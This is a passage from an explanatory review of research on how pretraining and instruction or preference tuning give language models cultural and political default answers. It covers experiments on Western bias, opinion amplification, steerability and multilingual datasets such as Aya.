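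*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model gives Western names and products higher probabilities than local ones, a default that users never see directly. It contains 19,530 names, dishes, places and similar items in nine Asian languages, along with 2,173 passages based on social media posts. In some passages only a local item fits the gap, as in a Korean post about a drink the writer has to try on a trip to Korea. The score is the percentage of Asian-Western pairs in which the model gives the Western item the higher probability.

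A model that used the clues in these passages should score close to 0%. The four open models, from the Llama, Qwen, Aya and Gemma families, mostly scored between 30% and 40%. Scores were only slightly higher in passages where any item would fit, so the clues made little difference. But a score below 50% means the models preferred the Asian items more often than not, so the results show poor use of context rather than a general preference for Western items in Asian languages.

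The score also tends to penalise long names, because Naous and colleagues calculated the probability of an item by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A foreign name that takes many tokens in Hindi or Korean could look improbable for that reason alone.

Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Naous and colleagues suggest that it had more relevant pretraining data. They could not check the data because none of the four developers had published it. However, they found that models tended to do better in languages whose scripts had more tokens in the model's vocabulary. Developers usually build that vocabulary from a large sample of text before pretraining, so instruction tuning is unlikely to explain this advantage.

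## Instruction data or pretraining as the source of the skew

An American default in a chatbot's answers could come from the pretraining text, the instruction data or both, and it is hard to tell which because the finished chatbot would look much the same in each case. The source matters to anyone who wants to remove the default, because a small team can afford to replace an instruction dataset, but very few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model again on different text.

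Researchers can try to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning by testing the same model before and after tuning, as the LocQA and CROQ researchers did. This shows what changed, but the cultural content of the tuning data may not be the cause, since tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions and list more answers. Tuning copies of one base model on different datasets, as in the CIDAR experiment, is more informative because any difference between the copies beyond chance must come from the data. Researchers can also tune different base models on the same data. Any differences that remain must come from the base models, though these usually differ in size and design as well as in their pretraining text.

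### How both answers can be true

Suppose that a base model has learned several cultural voices, meaning typical ways in which people from different places answer a question. The probability of an answer y is then

P(y) = Σ_k w_k P_k(y)

where P_k(y) is the probability of the answer in voice k, and w_k is the weight of that voice. The weights add up to 1. Pretraining supplies the voices and their starting weights. Suppose also that tuning leaves the voices alone and multiplies each weight by a factor m_k, which is larger for voices that resemble the reference answers:

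new w_k = w_k m_k / Σ_j (w_j m_j)

Suppose a base model can answer a prompt about a family quarrel in two voices. The American voice, with a weight of 40%, recommends speaking frankly, and the Indonesian voice, with a weight of 60%, recommends asking an uncle to mediate. If tuning on instruction data that leans American multiplies the American weight by 4 and the Indonesian weight by 1, the American share becomes 1.6/(1.6 + 0.6), or 73%. A chatbot that always gives the likelier answer will then recommend frankness every time.

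The table shows the American weight after tuning for this model and three alternatives. All the numbers are invented.

| Base model | Neutral instruction data | American-leaning instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| American voice starts at 40% | 40% | 73% |
| American voice starts at 10% | 10% | 31% |

The first chatbot would have recommended the uncle if its instruction data had been neutral, or if its base model had started at 10%. Either change alone would have prevented the American answer, so the instruction data and pretraining each caused it.

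The effects of the two stages don't add, so asking what percentage each contributed isn't useful. Replacing the instruction data lowers the American weight by 33 points and replacing the base model lowers it by 42, but replacing both lowers it by only 63, not 75. The effects do multiply when the weight is expressed as odds, with the instruction data multiplying the odds by 4 and the more American base model multiplying them by 6. But those figures still depend on which alternative dataset and base model are used for comparison.

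The model also suggests a limit to what tuning can do. If the Indonesian voice started at 1%, the data would have to favour it by a factor of 99 to raise it to 50%. In practice, the limit is probably less strict, because tuning can teach new content as well as reweight old content.

### Stances change early in tuning

The clearest evidence that instruction data is the source of the skew comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who trained copies of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either Alpaca or the English part of WildChat. At regular intervals during training, they asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether to "close the gates and stop immigration". GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral.

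Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability had roughly peaked after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supportive answer by 15. These shifts matched the datasets, in which 72.3% of WildChat's examples related to the test questions were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

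Each pair of copies started from the same base model, so the instruction data must explain most of the difference between them. A model that changes this much in the first tenth of its training is probably relying more on a way of answering it already had, which is the assumption behind the reweighting model.

Preference tuning usually changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effects minimal with two popular preference datasets, which slightly understates them. With one of the datasets, supportive answers about climate change rose by 20 points under PPO, the algorithm most associated with RLHF, and by 27 under SimPO, a relative of DPO. Both increases are larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration.

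They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in a pair mostly take the same stance and differ in length or tone. To test this, they had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. Using DPO to favour the supporting answers raised support for immigration by 53 points in the smallest Llama model. Favouring the opposing answers moved the model only partway towards opposing immigration, because it had rarely done so after SFT. This also fits the reweighting model, in which a voice with a low initial weight is hard to make dominant. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction, probably because it penalises departures from the SFT version.

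The experiment shows that ordinary instruction data can set a default that nobody intended, but it does not show that such data gave chatbots their American default. The results do not directly concern national cultures, since people within both Indonesia and the United States disagree about immigration. Alpaca's supportive answers may also simply reflect the teacher model's tendency to agree.

### Opinions move away from Jordan, China and Nigeria

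Ryan and colleagues tested national opinion more directly. They took the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that had responses from all of the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They measured how similar each model's answers were to each country's, then subtracted the similarity to another country from the similarity to the United States. A positive number means the model's answers were closer to those of Americans.

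| Country compared with the United States | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

Their other models showed similar trends, and all of them went from being closer to Nigerians to being closer to Americans. The gaps with Germany and Australia did not change significantly. Post-training therefore seems to have moved the models towards a group of countries that includes the United States, but the test does not show that the shift was specifically towards the United States.

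Part of the shift could be due to the similarity score's sensitivity to how confident a model is. A base model that spreads its probabilities almost evenly will tend to look like the country whose people are most divided. If Nigerians were more divided than Americans on these questions, training that made the model more confident could make it look less like Nigeria without changing which answers it favoured. It is also impossible to tell whether SFT or preference tuning caused the shift in Llama 2 Chat, because Meta never released the SFT version.

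The same researchers found a strong national preference in a reward model, but the preference had no visible effect on the chatbot. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the Starling reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it ranked the United States above every other country except Morocco. For the countries that American adults rated in a 2017 Gallup poll, the model's ranking correlated with the adults' ranking at 0.93.

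Ryan and colleagues then ranked the countries by the probability that various language models assigned to the same answers. Starling, a chatbot trained with this reward model, ranked countries much as its base model, Mistral, did. So did the other models built on Mistral, while the Llama models formed a separate group. Neither SFT nor preference tuning had changed these rankings much, which is evidence that the skew comes from pretraining. Preference tuning probably had little effect because its prompts were rarely about the merits of countries, and a reward model can only influence answers to the kinds of prompts it scores.

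For the same models, the evidence therefore points to post-training as the source of the skew in survey answers and to pretraining as the source of the skew in judgments about the merits of countries. These findings are compatible because the factors in the reweighting model depend on the data, so a dataset that changes how a model answers questions about politics may not change its ranking of flags.

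### Less disagreement within each country

A model can also misrepresent a country by making its people too alike. To measure this, Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models descriptions of about 60 words of real World Values Survey respondents and asked how each person had answered a question. The test covered 10,000 combinations of respondent and question from 12 countries. Its main measure was

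σ_r = spread of the predicted answers / spread of the real answers

where the spread is the standard deviation among people in one country on one question. A value of 1 means that the predictions vary as much as people do, and 0 means that the model predicts the same answer for everyone.

Llama 3.1 70B suits this test because the Allen Institute for AI has released several stages of the Tülu 3 model built on it. SFT cut the average spread from 1.22 to 0.59 times the human level, while accuracy rose by less than a point. SFT also created a gap between WEIRD and other countries, as the table shows.

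| Stage | Accuracy | Spread, WEIRD countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Final Tülu 3 | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version, then trained on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The last row shows Ziaei's attempt to improve the predictions by training on real survey answers to other questions. The predictions became more accurate but also more uniform. The spread for Nigeria fell to 0.11, compared with 0.87 for Great Britain. One question was whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The model predicted 1 for all 1,544 people, although the Kenyans' answers averaged 3.44. That is a poor prediction of the Kenyans' answers, even though most people would want a chatbot to give 1 as its own view.

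This looks like the loss of variety that CROQ found when OLMo models went through SFT. It isn't an American default, since the prompts named each person's country. It also suggests that instruction data could do uneven harm by leaving models with a fairly detailed picture of disagreement among Australians while reducing Nigerians to a single typical person.

The base model may already have had a gap that the test didn't show. Random answers are also widely spread in every country, so frequent guessing could have hidden it. The base model's average error was indeed larger than the SFT version's. However, it can't have been guessing most of the time, because its predictions for each country as a whole were closer to the real distribution than those of any other model in the test. The prompts also differed, since the base model got plain text instead of a chat.

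The results also rest on only six questions, and not every model showed the gap. It was 0.08 or less for the original Qwen 3.5 9B, and SFT on survey answers did not create one. Ziaei concludes that the base model matters as well as the training method. But Qwen's post-training also differed from Tülu's, so its smaller gap may not come from pretraining.

### Swapping the data between base models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) is the most direct comparison of the two stages. It used OLMo 7B, which is normally tuned on the Tülu 2 instruction data, and Google's T5 11B, which is normally tuned on FLAN. The study trained each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds.

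They studied cognitive biases rather than culture. An example is the framing effect, in which someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They scored each model on 32 biases by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt and to one designed to trigger the bias. They then tested whether scores were more similar among models with the same base or among models with the same instruction data.

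One of their measures is the silhouette score, which for each model is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other models in its group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. It is close to 1 for tight, separate groups and close to 0 when the grouping means nothing.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
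|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with the same base were about 11% closer to one another than to the rest. Models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer, and randomly grouped models were 1% closer. A second comparison, of Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had tuned on Tülu 2 or ShareGPT, gave the same ordering. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases and that instruction tuning only adjusts them.

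The ranking of pretraining above instruction data is convincing, but the size of the gap may be misleading. Even the better grouping scores only 0.104, so the groups overlap a great deal. With scores for individual scenarios instead of averages for each bias, grouping by instruction data was also statistically significant. Each dataset comparison was between Tülu 2 and either FLAN or ShareGPT, and Tülu 2 contains data from both. The base models, by contrast, differed in design and size as well as pretraining text, at least in the main experiment. Comparing very different base models but overlapping datasets tends to make pretraining look more important.

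It is also unclear how far the result applies to culture. Few reference answers have much to do with framing effects, but any answer about food, law or family has to assume some cultural setting. Instruction data might therefore influence cultural defaults more than it influences cognitive biases. A cultural version of this experiment would take little compute by the standards of the field, because it requires no new pretraining.

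### What a base model already lacks

Some cultural gaps are present before instruction tuning begins. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) traced them to particular text. They could do this because the Allen Institute publishes OLMo's pretraining data. They gave the OLMo 7B base model the CULTURE-GEN prompts about neighbours' food and clothes, then searched the pretraining data for documents that mentioned both the culture and the item the model named. They counted an item as memorised for a culture if the documents tied it unusually strongly to that culture, as with kimonos and Japan.

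Of the 110 cultures, 65 had no memorised clothing items, but only 13 had no memorised food items. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Most completions contained generic items. Items that the model produced for over half the cultures, such as T-shirts, accounted for 91% of the clothing answers. The model also used items from better-documented cultures when describing others, for example by saying that Korean neighbours wore kimonos.

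This is strong evidence that pretraining limits what a model can generate about less-documented places, since OLMo had not yet been trained on instruction data. In the reweighting model, tuning can raise the weight of a Trinidadian voice, but that voice would still include little information about clothes. The evidence is weaker for defaults, because a model doesn't always use the local facts it has.

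More text about a culture doesn't always help, however. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, asked models to pick out Arab and Western names, dishes and places from the same passages in Arabic and English. On place names in Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B was right 80.7% of the time for Arab places and 95.6% for Western ones. In English, the figures were 98.6% and 99.9%. If the model simply knew little about Arab places, it should have struggled with them in English too.

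Naous and Xu trace much of the problem to the Arabic language. The name of the dish *makloube* is also an ordinary adjective meaning "flipped", while "lasagna" written in Arabic letters has no other meaning. Accuracy fell for Arab names that appeared more than a million times in a large web archive, many of which were also everyday words. It also fell for names that were common words in Persian or Urdu, which use the same script. Accuracy was lowest for names that formed a single token, especially those with a second meaning, because both meanings then share that token.

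Instruction data is unlikely to be the main cause of such errors. XLM-R, which was never instruction-tuned, had an even larger gap when the researchers trained it to find place names in Arabic. It scored 64.1 on a 100-point accuracy measure for Arab places and 91.3 for Western ones. But neither this experiment nor the one on OLMo compared a base model with its tuned version, so they can't show whether tuning narrowed or widened the gaps.

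### Moral concepts before and after tuning

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did compare seven pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They looked for five moral concerns that psychologists have proposed as the foundations of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These are relevant to culture because societies seem to differ in how much weight they give to each, and the quarrel involving Barkin's friend set personal boundaries against loyalty and authority within the family.

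The researchers measured the models' internal states instead of asking them questions. For loyalty, for example, they averaged the states produced by short scenarios about loyalty and subtracted the average for other scenarios, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about loyalty lay further along that direction than other posts. This worked for all five concerns in all seven base models, so the models could distinguish these concerns before any instruction tuning.

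Tuning then changed how distinct the concerns were, differently in each model family. Care became more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity in Mistral 7B, while all five became less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers also added each direction to the models' internal states and measured how far this moved their answers to a moral questionnaire. Tuning made the answers easier to move in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and two to four times harder to move in the Qwen models.

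This supports the idea that pretraining supplies the moral perspectives and tuning changes how the model uses them. It doesn't show that pretraining supplies Western morals, because a base model that can distinguish loyalty from fairness may still favour either one.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

If tuning mainly changes weights, models should contain knowledge about other cultures that doesn't appear in their answers. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, looked for such knowledge about mythology. They chose 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, and recorded who fills each one in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Chinese and Egyptian.

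They then tested 18 open models in three ways. A simple classifier applied to a model's internal states identified a figure's tradition 79% of the time. Models chose the right figure for a tradition from a list of about ten 67% of the time, but supplied the right name without a list only 26% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models mostly have the knowledge but fail to produce it when they answer.

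That conclusion goes somewhat too far, because the tests aren't equally hard. The classifier's input sentence already contained the figure's name, and so did the list. Someone may recognise Perun as a Slavic god without being able to name the Slavic god of the sky. Spelling alone helps a lot, since a classifier that saw only the letters of the names was right 60% of the time. Some of the gap is therefore the ordinary difference between recognising a name and recalling it. But models also tended to choose figures from better-known traditions. When they chose wrongly from the list for a Roman figure, they picked the Greek equivalent 49% of the time, compared with about 11% if they had erred at random.

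Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, instead located the problem in the models' internal states. They copied these states from three tuned models into a second prompt that asked the model to list related concepts, which turned the states into readable words. The states already mixed features of some cultures into others, with a bias towards Western ones. Both accounts could be right, since one test asked about gods with a single correct name and the other about everyday matters such as holiday destinations and family games.

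Neither study compared a base model with its tuned version. If a tuned model has knowledge that it doesn't use, tuning may have suppressed that knowledge, or the base model may never have used it either. Giving the mythology test to both versions of the same model could distinguish these possibilities.

### What a cleaner test would need

Comparisons between base and tuned models are difficult because base models are hard to question. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to prompts for base models only, and Ziaei used an entirely different format. Noise in a base model's answers can also make tuning look more influential than it is. For example, a base model might favour an American answer over a local one by 70% to 30%, but ignore the question and pick at random 40% of the time. The measured share of American answers would then be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%, or 62%. If tuning only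 stops the guessing, the share rises to 70%, and the 8-point increase looks like skew from the instruction data even though the model's underlying preference hasn't changed.

The effect of the data's source is even harder to isolate. WildChat and Alpaca differ in who wrote the prompts, which model wrote the answers, and the length and variety of the conversations. Any of these differences could explain why one dataset produced neutral models and the other supportive ones. Comparing models from different countries rarely isolates the effect of pretraining either. AceGPT, for example, is built on a base model pretrained mostly on English.

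A better test would vary the writers' country while keeping the prompts and guidelines the same. Researchers would collect answers from writers in two countries, tune two base models on each set, and ask the four resulting models questions that name no country. If models tuned on the same answers shared a default, the writers would be the more important influence. If models with the same base shared a default instead, pretraining would be more important. The result would apply only to those writers and base models.

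## How the balance of opinions in the data changes a model's answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran a similar test with groups of Americans instead of writers from two countries. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only how many reference answers took each group's side.

The prompts came from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. For training, they used a model to reword half of the questions in 25 ways each. They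 used the other half to test whether a preference would spread to questions that training had not covered.

For each pair of groups, Liu and colleagues made 11 versions of the data, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, SFT then DPO then GRPO, and SFT then GRPO then DPO. Any stages before the last used evenly balanced data.

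DPO trained the model on pairs of answers, one from each group, and the mixture determined how often each group's answer was the preferred one. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, in this case eight, and training makes those that score above their average more likely. An answer scored well if it matched the group selected at the time, and the mixture determined how often each group was selected.

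### Exaggerating the majority

Liu and colleagues measured a model's leaning with an agreement score:

A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model chose the first and the second group's most common answer. If p is the first group's share of the training answers, the amplification score is A − p when p is above 0.5 and p − A when it is below. A positive score means that the model leans further towards the majority than its data does.

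Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic. If the tuned model gives the Democratic answer to 85 of 100 questions and the Republican answer to the other 15, its agreement score is 0.85 and its amplification is 0.15. The highest possible amplification for this mixture is 0.30, which occurs if the model gives the Democratic answer every time.

The table averages the amplification scores over the nine combinations of model and pair of groups.

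| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

On the questions that training covered, models exaggerated the majority on average, whichever training path was used. The average exaggeration could not exceed 0.25 because it leaves out the balanced and entirely one-sided mixtures, and SFT alone reached more than half of that maximum. On other questions, the models still moved towards the majority, but by less than the data implied. Most of that movement came as the first group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and more lopsided data added little.

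Some exaggeration is expected because the test counts only the model's most probable answer, which exaggerates a majority, as in the oven example. When Liu and colleagues compared full probabilities instead, amplification fell on every path, most of all after SFT, but did not disappear. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random would therefore probably exaggerate less than one that always picks the most likely option.

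Adding five general-knowledge questions for every opinion question hardly reduced the amplification. It fell much more when the training answers included a short chain of reasoning that led to the chosen option and the models reasoned before they answered. Their agreement scores then roughly equalled the shares in the data. A model trained on data that was 70% Democratic would still lean Democratic, but not by much more than its data.

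When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too, so models that had seen more Democratic answers tended to agree more with Republicans. This casts doubt on whether the models had learned opinions at all, since they had evidently learned, at least in part, which number to give rather than which view to express. Tuned models from the same families without this opinion training were also sensitive to option order.

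All the groups are American, so extending the results to countries is an inference. It seems reasonable to expect the same exaggeration, since the calculation doesn't depend on the groups being parties or religions. If 70% of the training answers about restaurant bills assume American tipping, a tuned model might assume it in more than 70% of its answers about bills, while its answers on subjects the data never mentions might change less. But real instruction datasets rarely ask the same question 25 times with conflicting answers, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

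### Undoing a preference

To test whether further training can remove a preference, Liu and colleagues used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose leanings ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained each version again on every mixture. The table shows what it took to bring the two most extreme versions to a roughly even balance (an agreement score between 0.4 and 0.6).

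| Second stage | Starting from a fully Republican model | Starting from a fully Democratic model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% Democratic answers | 50% Republican answers |
| DPO | 70% Democratic answers | Between 60% and 70% Republican answers |
| GRPO | Not reached, even with 100% Democratic answers | At least 80% Republican answers |

A second round of SFT on balanced data worked regardless of the starting point. DPO kept more of the old preference, and the stronger that preference was, the larger the opposing majority in the data had to be to change it. GRPO probably failed on the Republican model because it can reinforce only answers that the model produces, and this model almost never produced a Democratic one. *Value Drifts* reports a similar difficulty in using preference tuning to establish a stance that was rare after SFT.

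Adding both DPO and GRPO generally made a preference harder to remove. When DPO came first, four of the 11 Llama versions, five of Qwen's and eight of OLMo's never reached an even balance on any final mixture. Training in this order had also produced the least exaggeration, so a method that adds little skew may also remove little existing skew.

When later training reversed a model's preference, the new preference was also fragile. Liu and colleagues took models that gave Republican answers after the first stage of training and Democratic answers after the second, and undid half of the second stage's changes to their parameters. On average, 59% of the Democratic answers flipped back to Republican ones. When they did the same to models that had given Republican answers throughout, almost no answers changed.

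### Passing a preference to another model

Developers often train a model on answers from another model, called the teacher, as with Alpaca. Liu and colleagues tested whether this passes on the teacher's values even when the answers are about something else. They used pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teachers that leaned towards opposite groups. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets: general knowledge, school maths, and sentences with a gap to fill from two options. None of the questions asked for an opinion. Three smaller models then learned to reproduce the answers.

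The agreement scores of the two teachers in each pair differed by an average of 62.8 percentage points. Their students' scores differed by 5.6 points for OLMo 2 1B, 3.6 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.5 for Qwen3 1.7B. The difference between students was less than a tenth of that between their teachers, but it was consistently in the same direction, including on opinion questions that the teachers' training had not covered.

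A habit of choosing certain numbers could explain part of this. In the gap-filling task, which had numbered options like the opinion questions, the two teachers in a pair differed by as much as 65 points in how often they answered "1". But numbered options in the training data can't explain all of it, because preferences also passed through general-knowledge questions with lettered options and through written solutions to maths problems.

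These figures probably understate the effect of training on a teacher model's ordinary answers. Advice about a wedding or a difficult boss spells out many more values than a solution to a maths problem does. Liu and colleagues deliberately tested data with as little cultural content as possible, so it is notable that some of the teacher's values still passed to the model trained on it.

### Whether a one-sided model can still express the other side

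A skewed default would do less harm if users could override it by telling the model what they value. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether one-sided training damages this ability, which they call steerability. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions that GPT-4 wrote and students checked. The questions cover six dimensions of culture proposed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism versus collectivism, and each offers two actions, one for each end of a dimension. For example, in one question about a disagreement with a team leader, the choice is between defending one's own view and deferring to the leader's experience.

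The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train 12 copies of each of three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4), one towards each end of each dimension. They left every question about work and family out of training to test whether the effects would spread to new topics. They then asked the copies to answer normally, to answer according to a stated principle, and to say which action matched that principle. On the last two tasks, a copy passed a question only if it got both ends of the dimension right. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 on questions held out of training.

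| | Before training | After SFT | After extra training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which action fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Llama became much harder to steer early in training. After 48 of more than 1,300 training updates, the share of questions on which it followed both instructions had already dropped to 27%. The effects were about as strong on work and family as on the topics in the training data. The researchers also tried DPO and RLHF, each on one of the models. Both methods made the model harder to steer, particularly with settings that let it move further from its starting point.

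However, multiple-choice questions exaggerate the loss. Dierking and colleagues also removed the options and asked the model to answer in its own words. Another model then rated how far each answer followed the instruction, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. For instructions that went against the training, Llama's average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model could still argue for the opposing view, but did so less strongly. Its multiple-choice results may reflect a learned habit of picking a certain kind of option whatever the prompt says.

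That would also help to explain the last column. Dierking and colleagues trained the damaged models only to recognise which action fits which side, and the models regained their ability to follow instructions while their default mostly stayed the same. The researchers note that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may reflect practice with the format. Still, the recovery carried over to free text, which suggests that a developer could keep a particular default in a model that can still serve people who disagree with that default.

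Real data is rarely this one-sided, so Dierking and colleagues repeated the RLHF experiment with simulated raters who disagreed. At the strongest setting, a 75 to 25 split among raters had about the same effect as unanimity. The model chose the trained side by default on 93% of questions with the split and 92% when the raters were unanimous. When the raters split 55 to 45, it did so on 70%.

The standard theory of RLHF helps to explain why. If the reward model scores every answer on one side higher than every answer on the other by at least Δ, ideal training multiplies the odds of the favoured side by at least

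e^(βΔ)

where β is larger when training allows the model to move further from its starting point. With β at 50, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 148, while a gap of 0.01 multiplies them by only about 1.6. The reward models trained on a 75–25 split preferred the majority's answer on nearly every question, with typical gaps between 0.03 and 0.26. Those trained on a 55–45 split had typical gaps of no more than about 0.01.

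Dierking and colleagues also repeated the SFT experiment with questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. The share of questions on which the model could take either side fell from 46% to 31%. This drop was much smaller than in the original experiment, but it began from a lower starting point. Cultural prompting still works for most countries on models such as GPT-4o, so deployed models have lost far less of their ability to adopt different views than Llama did here. The experiment shows the effect one-sided data can have when nothing else in the training counteracts it.

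### Tuning moved model families in different directions

Released models learn from data that mixes many values, and tuning doesn't push every model in the same direction. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models short scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with someone's preference, and had them choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. In one scenario, a diner in the United States can tip 15–20% or round the bill to the nearest dollar.

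This resembles the issue in Barkin's story, where the chatbot put personal preference ahead of family harmony. If instruction tuning generally taught individualism, tuned models should allow more personal preferences than their base models do. The tuned Llama did, by a wide margin, and the tuned Qwen did slightly. DeepSeek and Mistral moved the other way. Mistral moved furthest, and its tuned version almost always chose the custom. Borah and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may favour the user's preference while training for respectful answers favours the custom, but they did not examine the tuning data.

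Choosing the local custom doesn't necessarily show that a model understands the culture. On average, the models followed local custom more in scenarios set in East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East, and allowed personal preferences more in Western and Latin American ones. They may have learned real differences in how strictly people enforce customs, or a stereotype that only Westerners make individual choices.

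A survey of 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States gives some reason to doubt the stereotype. Participants agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country, which suggests that customs look more negotiable to people who live with them. Variation in the models' answers was a poor guide to which scenarios divided people. Even for the best model, a small GPT-5.4 model, its correlation with people's disagreement was only 0.24. The test was limited because it was in English, allowed no compromise between the two options, and used preferences generated by GPT-4o.

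### Whether the form of a dataset matters

These experiments concern what the answers recommend. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether simpler properties of the text, such as how varied its vocabulary is, could predict how well a language model learns about culture from a dataset. A reliable measure of this kind would let developers choose data before paying for any training.

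The researchers collected nine to 13 tuning datasets in each of Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, including CIDAR, and measured how varied the wording was, how similar the examples were in meaning, and how neatly they fell into clusters. For each language, they used a statistical method to condense these measurements into three composite scores. They then trained separate copies of three already tuned models, from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, on each dataset and tested the copies on cultural knowledge, values and norms.

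Some correlations were very strong, such as the 0.85 in Arabic between the first composite score, which mainly reflects similarity in meaning, and Llama's results on one test of cultural knowledge. But no score predicted performance across languages and models, and in Japanese, higher first scores were associated with worse results on another knowledge test. Strong correlations are also easy to find by chance in a search this large. Three scores, three models and about a dozen tests produce more than 100 correlations for Arabic alone, each based on only nine datasets.

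Masoud and colleagues therefore tested the scores more directly. From five datasets per language, they selected examples near the high or low end of each composite score and compared them with random selections of the same size. In Japanese, examples high on the first score did better than random ones in eight of 15 comparisons and worse in only one. In Arabic, the third score, which mostly reflects richness of vocabulary, seemed the most useful. High-scoring examples did better than random ones in nine of 15 comparisons, but low-scoring examples did so in eight, so the results give little guidance on whether to choose richer or plainer vocabulary. The Chinese samples were too small for firm conclusions.

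Like the filters in *Self-Instruct*, these measures don't register whose customs an answer assumes, so it is not surprising that they travel badly.

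## Correcting the skew with different data or prompts

Most attempts to correct the skew change who writes the answers, whose opinions the model learns from, or how the model is prompted, rather than only choosing among existing datasets. Several of these methods help, but researchers have rarely tested whether the methods change what a model assumes when the user doesn't name a country.

### New writers

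The best-known attempt to recruit new writers is Aya, a volunteer project led by Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered and that the project produced 204,114 training pairs in 65 languages. About 2% of the pairs are in English, compared with 42.8% of OpenAssistant, another dataset written by volunteers.

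Contributors had to be fluent in a language but didn't need to know anything about AI. The organisers asked them for new examples that reflected their own culture, literature, history and region. Volunteers wrote 138,844 prompt-and-answer pairs from scratch, and the rest are edited versions of existing pairs. One Igbo prompt asks how people celebrate the new yam festival, and a Malay one asks what nasi lemak is (rice cooked in coconut milk). The Telugu volunteers included as many examples of Sathakam, a traditional genre of poetry, as they could find. Even a good translation of Alpaca would contain few such prompts.

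Participation was very uneven. Malagasy has 14,597 pairs and Kurdish has 79. The typical language had 15 contributors, but in 12 languages five people or fewer wrote all the pairs. Zulu and Sindhi had one contributor each, so one person's tastes become the default for all speakers of the language. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers stopped contributing when civil war broke out. Singh and colleagues also warn that the French pairs may cover France in detail but include little about Québec, Togo or Senegal, much as CIDAR's reviewers favoured their own countries.

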